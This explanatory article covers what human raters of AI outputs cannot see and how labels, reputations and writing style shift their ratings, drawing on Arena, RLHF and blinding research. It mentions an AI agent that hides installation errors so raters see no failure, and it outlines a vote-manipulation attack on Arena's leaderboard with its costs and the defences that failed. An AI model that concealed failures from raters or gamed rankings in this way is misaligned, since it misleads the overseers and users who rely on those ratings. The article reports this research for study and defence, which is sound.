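# What human raters of AI outputs are not shown, and how it affects their ratings

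## What do raters of AI outputs see, and what is kept from them?

Companies that build AI systems depend on people to judge their outputs. A rater, meaning anyone who scores or compares AI outputs, may be a contractor, a hired specialist, or an ordinary user who presses a button beneath an answer. Developers use the ratings to train new models, and public leaderboards use them to rank models. In June 2026, Arena (2026), the company behind a public website where anyone can compare models for free, reported more than 82 million votes on its site.

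Raters rarely see everything relevant to the output they are rating. The interface may not show which model wrote an answer, the web pages the model read, the commands it ran, or the conversation that led up to the reply. Some of these details are hidden to guard against bias. Others are left out because showing them would take time and money, or because a company wants to keep its plans private.

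### One comparison, from prompt to record

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the Arena website, which began in 2023 as a research project. A visitor types any prompt, and the site sends it to two models from its pool and shows their answers side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation with both models before voting that A is better, B is better, they are tied, or both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes that people cast while the names are visible do not count towards the rankings. Chiang and colleagues also used keywords to filter out conversations that mentioned a model or its maker, because such mentions can reveal which model is answering.

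Paid raters usually get more specific instructions than Arena visitors, who decide for themselves what "better" means. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a bot and choose between two candidate replies at every turn. Depending on the test, they asked workers to choose the reply that would be preferable in a long conversation, the one that sounded more human, or the more interesting one. They randomised the order of the replies so that a habit of picking the first one would not favour either model.

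Arena asks raters to choose between two answers because, as Chiang and colleagues explain, it is hard to hold a large crowd to one grading scale. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) supports this with 1.26 million blind Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed. Raters became stricter, and in fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But across the 2024 votes, the stronger model in a pair kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner.

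Each vote becomes a row in a log. In the public release that Chen and colleagues used, a row contains the two models, the vote, the time, a scrambled identifier for the voter, the language of the prompt, the number of turns, and the lengths of the prompt and answers. It also contains flags for code, mathematics and refusals, and difficulty tags that a language model added later. The release has no prompt or answer text, and no field for why the voter chose as they did or whether they checked anything first. Records like these, of which of two or more outputs raters preferred, are called preference data.

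### From votes to a score

To turn pairwise choices into a ranking, Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a single score. If q_A and q_B are the scores of models A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(q_A − q_B), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the formula predicts that raters will choose A in 73% of comparisons, because 1/(1 + e^−1) is about 1/1.37, or 0.73. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

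A computer estimates the scores by finding the set that makes the recorded votes most probable. Because the site shows some pairs of models far more often than others, Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of the chance that the site would draw that pair. They also attach a margin of error to every score. According to IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on the leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the text ranking in the week to 18 October 2026 with 1525 points (±9) from 4,892 votes, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 1507 (±8). If the points follow the chess rating convention, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, an 18-point lead means that voters would prefer Gemini to Claude about 53% of the time.

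The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every model's score changes none of the predictions. A leaderboard position therefore doesn't show whether a model's answers were good, or even correct, and it can't provide any information that the voters couldn't see.

### From votes to a reward model

Developers can also use preference data to train a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard example, OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, and trained the model in three steps.

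First, the labelers wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3, an existing language model, to imitate them. Next, the labelers ranked four to nine outputs for the same prompt, which gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number predicting how much raters would like the answer. In the third step, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. A penalty kept the language model from changing too much during this step.

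The second step rests on the same formula as the leaderboard. For each pair, the training procedure computes a loss, a number it tries to make small:

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l),

where r_w is the reward model's score for the answer the labeler preferred and r_l its score for the other one. If the preferred answer scores 1 higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 lower, the loss is 1.31, and the procedure shifts the reward model's parameters to bring the two scores into the labeler's order. The main difference from the leaderboard lies in what receives a score. Arena's calculation gives one to each model, whereas a reward model can score any answer, including answers no human has read.

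Reward models are trained to predict raters' choices, so they can stand in for raters, but they also inherit raters' mistakes. The training data don't distinguish answers that were right from answers that only looked right to the labeler. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy.

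The same votes can now be used both to train models and to rank them. Arena trains a reward model on millions of its users' choices and uses the votes it predicts to rank newly launched models before enough people have voted. In the company's own test on models released after April 2026, the resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the human one. That is good evidence that the reward model reproduces voters' preferences, but it doesn't show whether voters saw enough to judge well. In October, Arena (2026) also described training image generators partly on 5 million preference votes. One of those generators then reached second place on Arena's own text-to-image leaderboard.

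### Blinding and its origin in clinical trials

Not telling raters which model or person produced an output is called blinding. The practice comes from clinical trials, where researchers try to keep patients, staff and the people who assess the results from knowing who received which treatment. Someone who hopes a new operation works may see improvement where a neutral colleague would not. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, an overview of the method, no analytical technique can reliably correct for such a bias once it has entered a study.

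Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2013), in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, measured the size of the bias using trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had scored the same outcome in the same patients. In one trial of a wrinkle filler, the investigator who gave the treatment inspected patients' faces, while three blinded investigators scored photographs. Across 16 trials with 2,854 patients, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the pooled treatment effect by 68%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 14% to 230%, so the direction of the bias is much more certain than its size.

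A companion review, *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012), covered 21 trials with yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a wound had healed. Unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratios by 36% on average, although in the typical trial with such data they agreed with the blinded assessors on 78% of the assessments. Reclassifying a median of 3% of patients per trial would have been enough to cancel the difference. Because a few errors in the same direction can distort a result this much, a laboratory that reports high agreement between its raters has not shown that their ratings are good.

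Most of the outcomes in both reviews required personal judgment. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that the average effect of unblinded assessment was negligible when researchers pooled subjective outcomes with objective ones. Choosing the better of two chatbot answers is probably mostly subjective, while checking whether a program runs is mostly objective. The medical percentages do not carry over to AI outputs, so measuring how much a visible model name changes ratings requires experiments on AI outputs.

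The comparison with medicine also fails in a more basic way, because raters of AI outputs often see much less of what they are judging. A blinded assessor doesn't know who received the filler but can still look at the wrinkles, though less well in a photograph than in person. A rating interface that hides the source of an answer to remove bias can easily also hide the evidence raters need to judge the answer.

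### What else the rater may lack

What information raters lack depends on the job. Arena visitors write their own prompts, so they know what they wanted. The InstructGPT labelers had written instructions, training and a chat room where researchers answered their questions, but most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues asked the labelers to infer each customer's intent from the prompt and to skip any that were too unclear. The researchers acknowledged that a labeler's reading could differ from what the customer meant.

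Raters may also lack context when they judge conversations. Some evaluations show them a single reply, or a chat between a bot and somebody else. A rater who sees only one reply cannot notice that the bot has been repeating itself for several turns. Reusing old chats saves a lot of money, as Smith and colleagues point out, but raters who didn't take part in them may find them harder to judge.

When a model searches the web or operates software, raters may not see most of its work. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of ChatGPT users who rated responses thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing the online content the model had read. They also describe a hypothetical assistant that suppresses error messages when installing software, so the user sees no errors even though the installation failed. Both are cases of partial observation, in which the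 rater sees only some of what the model saw or did. Lang and colleagues derive mathematically what training on such ratings rewards.

Other information is withheld from raters for commercial reasons. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, developers may test several unreleased variants of a model on the public site. Each variant runs under an anonymous label until it has at least 1,000 votes or its developer withdraws it, and the developer receives the results privately. Voters cannot tell which model version (the specific weights and settings) is answering, or what the developer will decide based on their votes.

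| What the rater may lack | Example | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model's name | Arena shows it only after the vote | Design: blinding |
| The model's version | Unreleased variants run on Arena under codenames | Secrecy, though blinding would hide it until the vote anyway |
| The sources the model used | ChatGPT users rate an answer without the web content behind it, as Lang and colleagues describe | Cost: reading the sources takes time, and the interface leaves them out |
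| The model's actions | An agent conceals an error during an installation, in the hypothetical case of Lang and colleagues | Cost: full logs can run to thousands of lines |
| The earlier conversation | Raters judge one reply in isolation, a practice that Smith and colleagues criticise | Cost: single replies and old chats are cheaper to rate |
| The user's aim | The labelers of Ouyang and colleagues had to guess it from the prompt | Cost, mostly: hired raters stand in for users, who are not there to ask |
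| The purpose of the job | A voter helps a developer choose between private variants on Arena without knowing it | Secrecy |

The reasons in the right-hand column can overlap. A company may first leave information out as a saving, then keep leaving it out partly for privacy. Sometimes a question has to be dropped because raters lack the information to answer it. Early in the InstructGPT project, labelers marked whether an output was potentially harmful. Ouyang and colleagues dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They asked instead about things labelers could see in the text itself, such as violent content or language that denigrates a protected group.

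## How much does knowing the source change a rating?

Hróbjartsson and colleagues found that assessors in clinical trials exaggerated a treatment's effect when they knew who had received it. For AI outputs, the comparable quantity is the label effect, which is how much the stated source changes a rating when the output stays the same. Researchers measure it by showing the same text to randomly chosen groups and varying only what they tell each group about its author. One group may see no author, another the true one, and another a false one. False labels help researchers check whether the text itself explains readers' preference. It can't if readers favour whichever text is labelled human, even when an AI wrote it.

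### Human and AI labels

In *The Human-Authorship Halo* (2026), Haverals and Martin used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of the retellings from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the book's plainest version in the same 30 styles. Each of 556 people then compared five pairs of passages, one from the book and one from GPT-4, and picked the passage that better matched the named style. Some people saw the passages labelled only "A" and "B", some saw the true authors' names, and some saw the names swapped. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

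| Labels on the two passages | People who chose GPT-4's passage | AI judges' choices of GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The researchers define the bias as the share in the bottom row minus the share in the middle row, which is 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for the AI judges. Each figure combines two effects, because swapping the labels takes the human label off one passage and puts it on the other. Among people, true labels lowered the share for GPT-4's passages by 7.5 points compared with no labels, while a false human label raised it by 6.2. Truthful labeling therefore had about half the effect of the full 13.7 points.

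The effect is still large compared with the gaps between models on a leaderboard. The odds that a person would choose GPT-4's passage were 1.75 times higher with swapped labels than with true ones. That equals about 97 points on the chess rating scale, while 18 points separated Arena's top two text models in October. The comparison is only a rough guide to the size of the effect, because every competitor on Arena is an AI and would carry the same AI label.

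Some of the 13.7-point bias among people may reflect Queneau's fame, because one label credited him, a celebrated author, and his translator, while the other named a piece of software. Haverals and Martin tried evenly matched labels ("AI-authored" and "Human-authored") and also credited one passage to an "award-winning AI", and the bias stayed about the same, but they ran these follow-ups only on AI judges. The task was also narrow, because participants judged how well a passage fitted a style and not whether it was useful or true.

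The AI judges also had to explain their choices, and their explanations changed with the labels. Wright's version of the Cockney exercise spells out the accent phonetically, while GPT-4's relies on slang. With true labels, the AI judges chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 runs and praised Wright's spelling as a commitment to the dialect. With swapped labels, they chose GPT-4's version in 35 of 39 runs, and some called the same spelling a caricature. So a fluent justification for a rating doesn't prove that the label had no effect on it. People shifted by only 11.6 points on this exercise, but they gave no reasons, so the study can't show whether their explanations would have changed in the same way.

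Other experiments found an effect in the same direction. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), raters had little preference between unlabeled human and AI texts, but preferred texts labeled "Human Generated" even when the researchers had swapped the labels. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content -- Until They Know It's AI* (2025), Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues ran a field experiment with human and AI answers to popular questions, and told a random half of the participants where each answer came from. Participants preferred the AI answers overall, but the preference shrank significantly when they knew the source. The abstract gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the drop, so it supports only the direction of the effect. *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (2023) lists earlier reports of the same dislike of AI work, covering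 Airbnb profiles, paintings and translations.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) has the best sample. In mid-2024, the researchers showed 3,861 British adults, drawn at random from postal addresses, a mock BBC article about a universal basic income. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, readers who had first seen a short explanation of generative AI reacted less strongly to the label.

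The 4% shift and the 13.7-point shift measure different things, so the first is not necessarily a smaller effect. A very small change in opinion can reverse a rater's choice between two similar texts. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label that adds 0.56 to a model's score, roughly the effect of the swap in the Queneau experiment, raises the model's expected share of choices against an equal rival from 50% to 64%. If the model's score is already 2 higher than its rival's, the same label raises its share only from 88% to 93%. Labels therefore distort comparisons most when models are closely matched, which is also when laboratories most need ratings to choose between them.

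AI outputs can still rate higher than human ones despite the penalty for being AI-made, if their lead is large enough. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reports a penalty of 21.2 percentage points when people recognised an advertisement as AI-made, but the AI advertisements still beat the human ones after the researchers subtracted it. Recognising an advertisement as AI-made differs from being shown a randomly assigned label, however, because people who spot AI writing may also have different tastes from people who don't.

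In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 readers with a background in machine learning to rate research abstracts that a person had written, a model had written, or a model had edited from a human draft. Some readers were told who had written each abstract, while others had to guess. The readers could not reliably tell the versions apart, yet their ratings varied with what they believed about the author. Among the readers who guessed, the belief could have influenced the rating, or their opinion of the abstract could have influenced the belief. For example, someone who finds an abstract vague may conclude that a machine wrote it. Distinguishing between these explanations requires assigning authorship labels at random.

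### Claims about how good the model is

People who rate answers inside a chatbot already know that an AI wrote them. They may also have read that the model is the newest or most capable of its kind. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested the effect of such claims. They recruited 162 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave each one chatbot to work with. Participants first read a landing page with the chatbot's supposed name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity.

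The page often described the wrong model. A participant using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5, or the other way round. The researchers used three GPT models and three Claude models, and paired each with every description from its own family. They called participants "oversold" if the page described a stronger model than the one they were using, and "undersold" if it described a weaker one. The oversold group, the undersold group and the group with accurate pages had 54 people each.

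The pages affected ratings before anyone typed a prompt. Oversold participants rated the chatbot's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, against 4.79 among undersold participants, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. Their average ratings of its usefulness and ease of use were 4.21 and 3.96 out of 5, respectively. Participants then used the chatbot to recreate a picture, write a job application message and invent funny acronyms. Afterwards, the oversold group lowered its ratings and the undersold group raised its own. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap narrowed but did not close. Their t-tests compare the groups before use, so the evidence that the gap lasted is weaker than the evidence for the initial gap.

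The way the groups were built also complicates the comparison after use. The strongest model in a family can't be oversold, because there is no better one to advertise. As a result, two-thirds of the oversold group used the weakest model in its family, and two-thirds of the undersold group used the strongest. If the oversold group still gave higher ratings at the end, the landing page's influence is more impressive, because that group had used worse models on average. But a simple before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of the description with that of the model, so the researchers adjusted for the model each person actually used when they analysed how far impressions had moved.

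They also had GPT-5 grade what each participant produced. Better models led to better work (a statistically significant coefficient of 0.44), but the description had no clear effect (0.14, not significant). With 162 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect of the description. The change in a participant's opinion of the chatbot was almost unrelated to the quality of the work. It tracked much more closely whether the participant felt that the chatbot had met expectations, though a pleased participant would probably give high marks on both questions.

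Descriptions can also change the output that people rate. In the acronym task, participants who had been given an oversold description of the chatbot sent more messages, but shorter ones, and the acronyms they submitted stayed closer to the chatbot's wording. Participants given an undersold description wrote longer messages and built on the chatbot's suggestions more often. An experiment with a finished text can hold the output fixed while the label varies, but in a live conversation the label affects what the user types, and therefore what the model replies.

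Morabito and colleagues conclude that the preference data behind public leaderboards measure expectation management at least as much as the model. Their experiment doesn't support a claim that broad, because participants rated a single chatbot whose supposed name they knew, whereas Arena, a public leaderboard, counts only blind votes. The conclusion fits ratings collected inside a company's own product much better, since users there have usually seen the company's description of the model.

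*Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, CHI 2026) studied a different claim, that a model is small and saves energy. Its 365 British participants chose between two versions of a fictional model, one with five stars for performance and one with three. Both versions ran on GPT-4o mini. A randomly selected group also saw energy grades, an F for the five-star version and a B for the three-star one. The grades raised the share who chose the three-star version from 4.7% to 39.3%.

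Among the 173 people who saw the energy grades, those who picked the efficient version were less satisfied than those who picked the five-star version (median 5.33 against 6.00) and gave lower quality ratings (median 5.00 against 5.33). Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, by analogy with patients who respond to an inactive pill because they expect it to work.

Self-selection could also explain the result. Participants were randomly assigned to see the energy grades or not, but they chose which version to use. The researchers tried to reduce this problem by analysing only the group that saw the grades, but that doesn't remove it. In their data, the grades had more influence on people with strong environmental attitudes, so the users of the two versions probably already differed. Perhaps people who care about energy use are also harder to please. Both versions used the same model,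 which rules out a real difference in capability but not a difference between the users. Assigning the three-star and five-star descriptions at random would have removed the self-selection. The random landing pages of Morabito and colleagues make an expectation effect plausible here too, but the gap in the GREGALE experiment doesn't reliably measure its size.

### Company names

None of this shows how much a particular company's name changes a rating. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) tested how company names affect AI judges. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a blog post for ten titles, and all three then judged all 30 posts. The judges saw the posts with no names, with the true names, or with the names rotated among the three models in one of two false arrangements.

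The "Claude" name tended to raise scores and the "Gemini" name to lower them. The clearest case is Claude judging its own posts, where only the names changed. Claude picked its own posts as the best 46.7% of the time without names, 60% under its own name, 54% under ChatGPT's and 18% under Gemini's. Across the experiment, choices of the best post changed by up to 50 percentage points, while scores for coherence, informativeness and conciseness changed by no more than 12. This fits the pattern in which a small change of opinion can flip a choice. The experiment was small, however, with only ten titles and three judges. Each rotation also changed the names on all the competing posts, so a drop for one post may partly reflect a rival getting a name the judges favored.

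It would be a mistake to apply these numbers to people, because all 13 AI judges in the Queneau experiment were more biased than the human average. The closest human evidence comes from the landing pages of Morabito and colleagues, which named specific GPT and Claude models but never put one company's name on the other's model. The pages also showed capability scores with each name, and the researchers say that the reputations of specific models remain untested. None of these experiments randomly assigned rival company names to the same answer for human raters. Such an experiment may exist elsewhere, but without it we can't reliably say how many points a famous name adds to a human rating.

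### When a label changes little

A label adds little when people already know what it says. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. One group saw no disclosure, and another saw a card and a permanent banner saying the content was AI-generated. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 in the first group and by 13.1 in the second. The banner didn't noticeably change how warmly people felt towards the chatbot either.

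This result is stronger evidence than an ordinary failure to find a difference, which may only mean the study was too small. The researchers decided in advance to treat an effect within 3.7 points either way as practically nothing, and their data ruled out anything larger. Nearly everyone who saw the banner remembered it, so poor visibility does not explain the result. But 98% to 99% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, said they had been talking to an AI. Almost 30% of the people who saw no label remembered seeing one.

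The effect also depends on what people judge. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the AI label made the article seem less accurate and made readers less interested in the policy, but it had no statistically significant effect on their support for it. Akpinar and colleagues describe an experiment by Rae in which an AI label did not change readers' trust in the quality of the text but made them think the writer was less qualified. A questionnaire that covers only one of these judgments can therefore miss a label effect or make it look more general than it is.

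A rule that raters can check may also protect them from the influence of labels, but only if they check it. One of the Queneau exercises is a lipogram, a text written without a chosen letter, here "e". Wright's translation follows the rule, while GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. Among people who saw true labels, 12 of 31 chose GPT-4's version. When the labels were swapped, so that GPT-4's version was marked as human, only 6 of 33 chose it. The human label usually helped a passage, but it gave no advantage here. With so few readers, the drop could easily be chance. The AI judges could also have checked for the letter, yet they chose GPT-4's version in 29% of runs with true labels and 64% with swapped ones.

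### When the source is evidence

Raters sometimes have good reason to use the label, although all these experiments treat it as a source of error. For example, a rater may be unable to verify a medical answer but know that model A gets such questions right 90% of the time and model B only 60%. That rater can reasonably trust an answer from A more. The source matters less if the rater can also run a test that 95% of correct answers pass, along with 10% of wrong ones. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, passing the test multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 95/10, or 9.5. For an answer from A, the odds rise from 9 to 1 to about 86 to 1, a probability of 99%. For an answer from B, they rise from 1.5 to 1 to about 14 to 1, or 93%. The gap between the two models' answers therefore shrinks from 30 percentage points to about 5. Raters who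 can't see the evidence for an answer have the most reason to rely on its source, but they are also the easiest to mislead with a false label.

A false-label experiment can show that a label influenced people without showing that they reasoned badly, because a sensible reader who trusts an accurate source will also trust text falsely attributed to it. To call the shift in ratings a bias, researchers also need to know whether the true label would have predicted quality on that task. In the Queneau experiment, GPT-4's name apparently did not predict worse writing, at least by the readers' own standard, since those who saw no labels slightly preferred its passages. Rating the same passages lower once GPT-4's name appeared therefore looks like prejudice. The lower accuracy ratings for an article by ChatGPT are easier to defend, because language models invent facts and most readers had no quick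 way to check the article.

Ignoring the source can be a mistake too. In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), participants rated ChatGPT's texts about as competent and trustworthy as human ones, even when they knew the source. The researchers saw this as a risk because ChatGPT was prone to errors and readers weren't adjusting for them, though ignoring the source would be fair in a test of literary taste.

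Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment included a disclosure that people were right to use. A third group saw the AI label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, which were to argue for the policy and conceal that goal. The chatbot worked exactly as before, but the shift in support fell to 6.3 points, about half of what it had been. Compared with people who saw only the AI label, this group rated the conversation as more manipulative and the chatbot about 5 points colder out of 100. This counts as a label effect, because a stated fact about the source lowered the ratings. But the chatbot really was trying to persuade people while hiding its purpose, and they were much less likely to notice this without the disclosure.

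Accurate information about a source can make a rating less useful, depending on what the rating is for. Someone deciding whether to follow a piece of medical advice should want to know which model gave it. But a researcher testing whether model A is still better than model B needs ratings that aren't influenced by A's past results. If raters favour A because it has won before, their new ratings partly repeat the old ones, and A can keep its lead for a while even if its answers get worse.

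## Does removing the model's name hide which model it is?

Researchers can hide a model's name to keep its reputation from affecting its ratings. But models write in different ways, so the text itself can reveal which model produced it. Identifying a model from its output alone is called de-anonymisation. Software does this very accurately. People seem to be much worse at it, although few studies have tested them. A model's style can also affect a rating when the rater doesn't know which model wrote the text.

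### How an answer gives its author away

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on 10,000 answers from each model. It correctly identified which model had written new answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

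Word choice reveals much about which model wrote an answer. Accuracy barely fell when the researchers shuffled the words of each answer into random order. The first token of an answer (a word or part of one) was enough for about 50% accuracy, probably in part because of stock openings such as "Certainly!" Formatting and length had a fairly small effect. With four smaller models, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 91.4% when the models were told to write in plain text, and to 93.0% when they were limited to 100 words.

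Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. Given an answer from one of four sizes of Qwen2.5, the classifier picked the right size 59.8% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. It could barely detect a change in the settings that control how randomly a single model picks its words. So the developer is usually easier to identify from an answer than the exact model version.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tested whether answers from each of 22 Chatbot Arena models could be told apart from the other models' answers. Judging by length alone was right 63% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With counts of each word and well-chosen prompts, accuracy passed 95% for most models. Unsafe requests were among the prompts that separated the models best, probably because models differ in what they refuse and how they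 word a refusal. When asked who they were, all seven models in one test gave their own name or their developer's more than 90% of the time, though usually only the family name. Arena already discards votes from conversations that mention such names.

Response speed could be another clue on a live site, if one model starts answering at once and the other pauses for half a minute. Both studies classified finished text, so their figures don't account for speed.

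### Anonymous votes on Arena

Someone who can identify a model on Arena can vote for or against it every time. The Arena study simulated this with the site's past votes, assuming that the attacker recognised the target 95% of the time. Moving a model to first place took about 700 dishonest votes from second place and about 3,100 from fifth. Because the site picks models at random, the larger attack also required about 206,000 interactions, most of them without the target model, and a site can notice that much traffic.

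Without any defences, the attack would have cost about $440, nearly all of it for building the classifiers. The researchers calculated how much defences such as compulsory logins, limits on votes per account, CAPTCHA puzzles and a rule against repeated prompts would add to that cost. They estimated that the rule against repeated prompts would add about $2.20 per vote, but they didn't test any of the defences on real attackers.

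The researchers used simulations to test one defence, a statistical check for accounts with unusual voting patterns. It caught crude attackers but missed those whose other votes looked ordinary. Adding random noise to the published scores made these attackers detectable too, but it also made the leaderboard less accurate. The researchers had told Arena about the weakness in August 2024, and Arena said it knew of no attempt to exploit it. The site already had bot detection and has since added other protections, so the 2024 costs may no longer apply.

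### Predicting preferences from the source alone

A model's identity can also affect preference data when every rater is honest. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited EmoPrefer, a dataset in which human annotators compared two AI-written descriptions of the emotions in a video clip and chose the more accurate one. Developers use the dataset to test whether AI judges can predict those choices, assuming that this requires understanding the video.

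A simple classifier based on word frequencies was 99.5% accurate at identifying which of seven systems had written a description, compared with 14.3% for guessing. The researchers then tried to predict the annotators' choices in 1,625 pairs, using a program that was given neither the video nor the descriptions.

| What the predictor used | Score out of 100 (random guessing gives about 50) |
|---|---|
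| Length of the two descriptions | 56.1 |
| Identity of the two systems | 65.5 |
| The descriptions themselves (trained judge) | 66.5 |
| The descriptions, video frames and audio (trained judge) | 66.8 |

The trained judges did only slightly better than a program whose sole input was which model had written each output. When the researchers randomly shuffled the models' identities, the program's score fell to 47.3.

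None of this shows that the annotators recognised the systems or were prejudiced for or against any of them. The systems' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%, and some may have described the clips better. Whenever models differ in quality, their identities will predict votes to some extent. The Bradley–Terry model behind Arena's ranking relies on this, predicting each vote from one score per model.

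The audit does more to undermine the claim that a judge must have checked the video to score well. In 552 pairs, the annotator preferred the description from the system that usually did worse, but the trained judges still sided with the usual winner in 63% to 80% of them. Some of the annotators' choices in these pairs may be mistakes, because only one person labelled each pair. But a reward model trained on similar data could learn the same shortcut and reward the style of a system that usually wins, even when its answer is wrong.

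### What human raters recognise

In most recognition studies, people try to tell human writing from AI writing, which is a different task from telling two models apart. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments of news articles and could not reliably tell human articles from those by six language models. By contrast, *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) reports that expert annotators were 87.6% accurate on about 9,000 examples. Experience probably explains part of the gap, though the studies also used different texts.

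*Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns* (Ozcan and Allaf, 2026) is one of the few studies to test whether raters can identify which of several models wrote an answer when the names are hidden. Three orthodontists scored answers from Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini without seeing the names. Afterwards, each reread 30 of the answers and guessed which model wrote each one, with "unsure" as an option. They were right 42%, 38% and 47% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance, and Ozcan and Allaf concluded that the blinding had worked.

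That is reasonable as far as easy recognition goes, but the sample is too small to rule out a weaker ability. All three raters scored above chance. Even if all 90 guesses counted, the average of 42% would be about 1.8 standard errors above it, which is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. (Neither 42% nor 38% corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 30, so the percentages probably leave out the "unsure" replies.)

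The orthodontists also had an obvious clue, because Gemini's English answers averaged 547 words, about twice as many as those of the other two models. They apparently made little use of it when guessing, yet longer answers got much higher scores, with a correlation of 0.75 between length and total score. A rater can favour long answers without knowing that Gemini wrote them, so hiding the model's name does not prevent this.

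Blinding sometimes fails almost completely with expert raters. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) compared answers about oral cancer from models with and without access to a clinical guideline. They deleted the citations from every answer so that these would not reveal which models had used the guideline. Three surgeons still guessed correctly in 98.5% of 1,498 guesses, although they were guessing whether a model had the guideline, not which model it was.

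Vollmer and colleagues suspect that the answers were recognisable partly because they were better, being more complete and more closely tied to the guideline. If so, editing could not have hidden the difference without also removing what the surgeons were supposed to judge. The researchers did not base causal claims on the human ratings. They relied mainly on retrieval logs and an automated judge, and treated the human ratings as supporting evidence.

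A rater who recognises the source may still give the same rating. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), participants' ability to tell therapists' answers from AI answers did not significantly predict their ratings. Raters' ability to identify a source whose name was removed therefore shows that bias is possible, not that it occurred. To test for bias, researchers would have to vary the labels at random, as in the experiments on label effects.

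### Measuring whether a blind held

Clinical researchers often check a blind by asking people which treatment they think they are dealing with. Bang's blinding index turns the replies into one number:

index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all raters.

Raters who answer "unsure" count only in the denominator. If 60 out of 100 raters guess right, 20 guess wrong and 20 are unsure, the index is (60 − 20)/100 = 0.4. It would be 1 if everyone guessed right, −1 if everyone guessed wrong, and 0 if right and wrong guesses were equal in number. Researchers disagree about how high an index is acceptable. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, a study of acupuncture trials, counts a group as unblinded at 0.2 or above, while *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network*, a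 chiropractic trial, accepts values up to 0.30, so 0.4 is too high by either standard.

Researchers calculate Bang's index separately for each group, and a single group's figure can mislead. Suppose raters can't tell human texts from AI texts but call 70% of all the texts AI. They would be right about 70% of the AI texts and wrong about 30%, which gives an index of 0.4. For the human texts, the figures would be reversed, giving −0.4. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* criticises Bang's index for assuming that people who can't tell the groups apart will choose each answer equally often.

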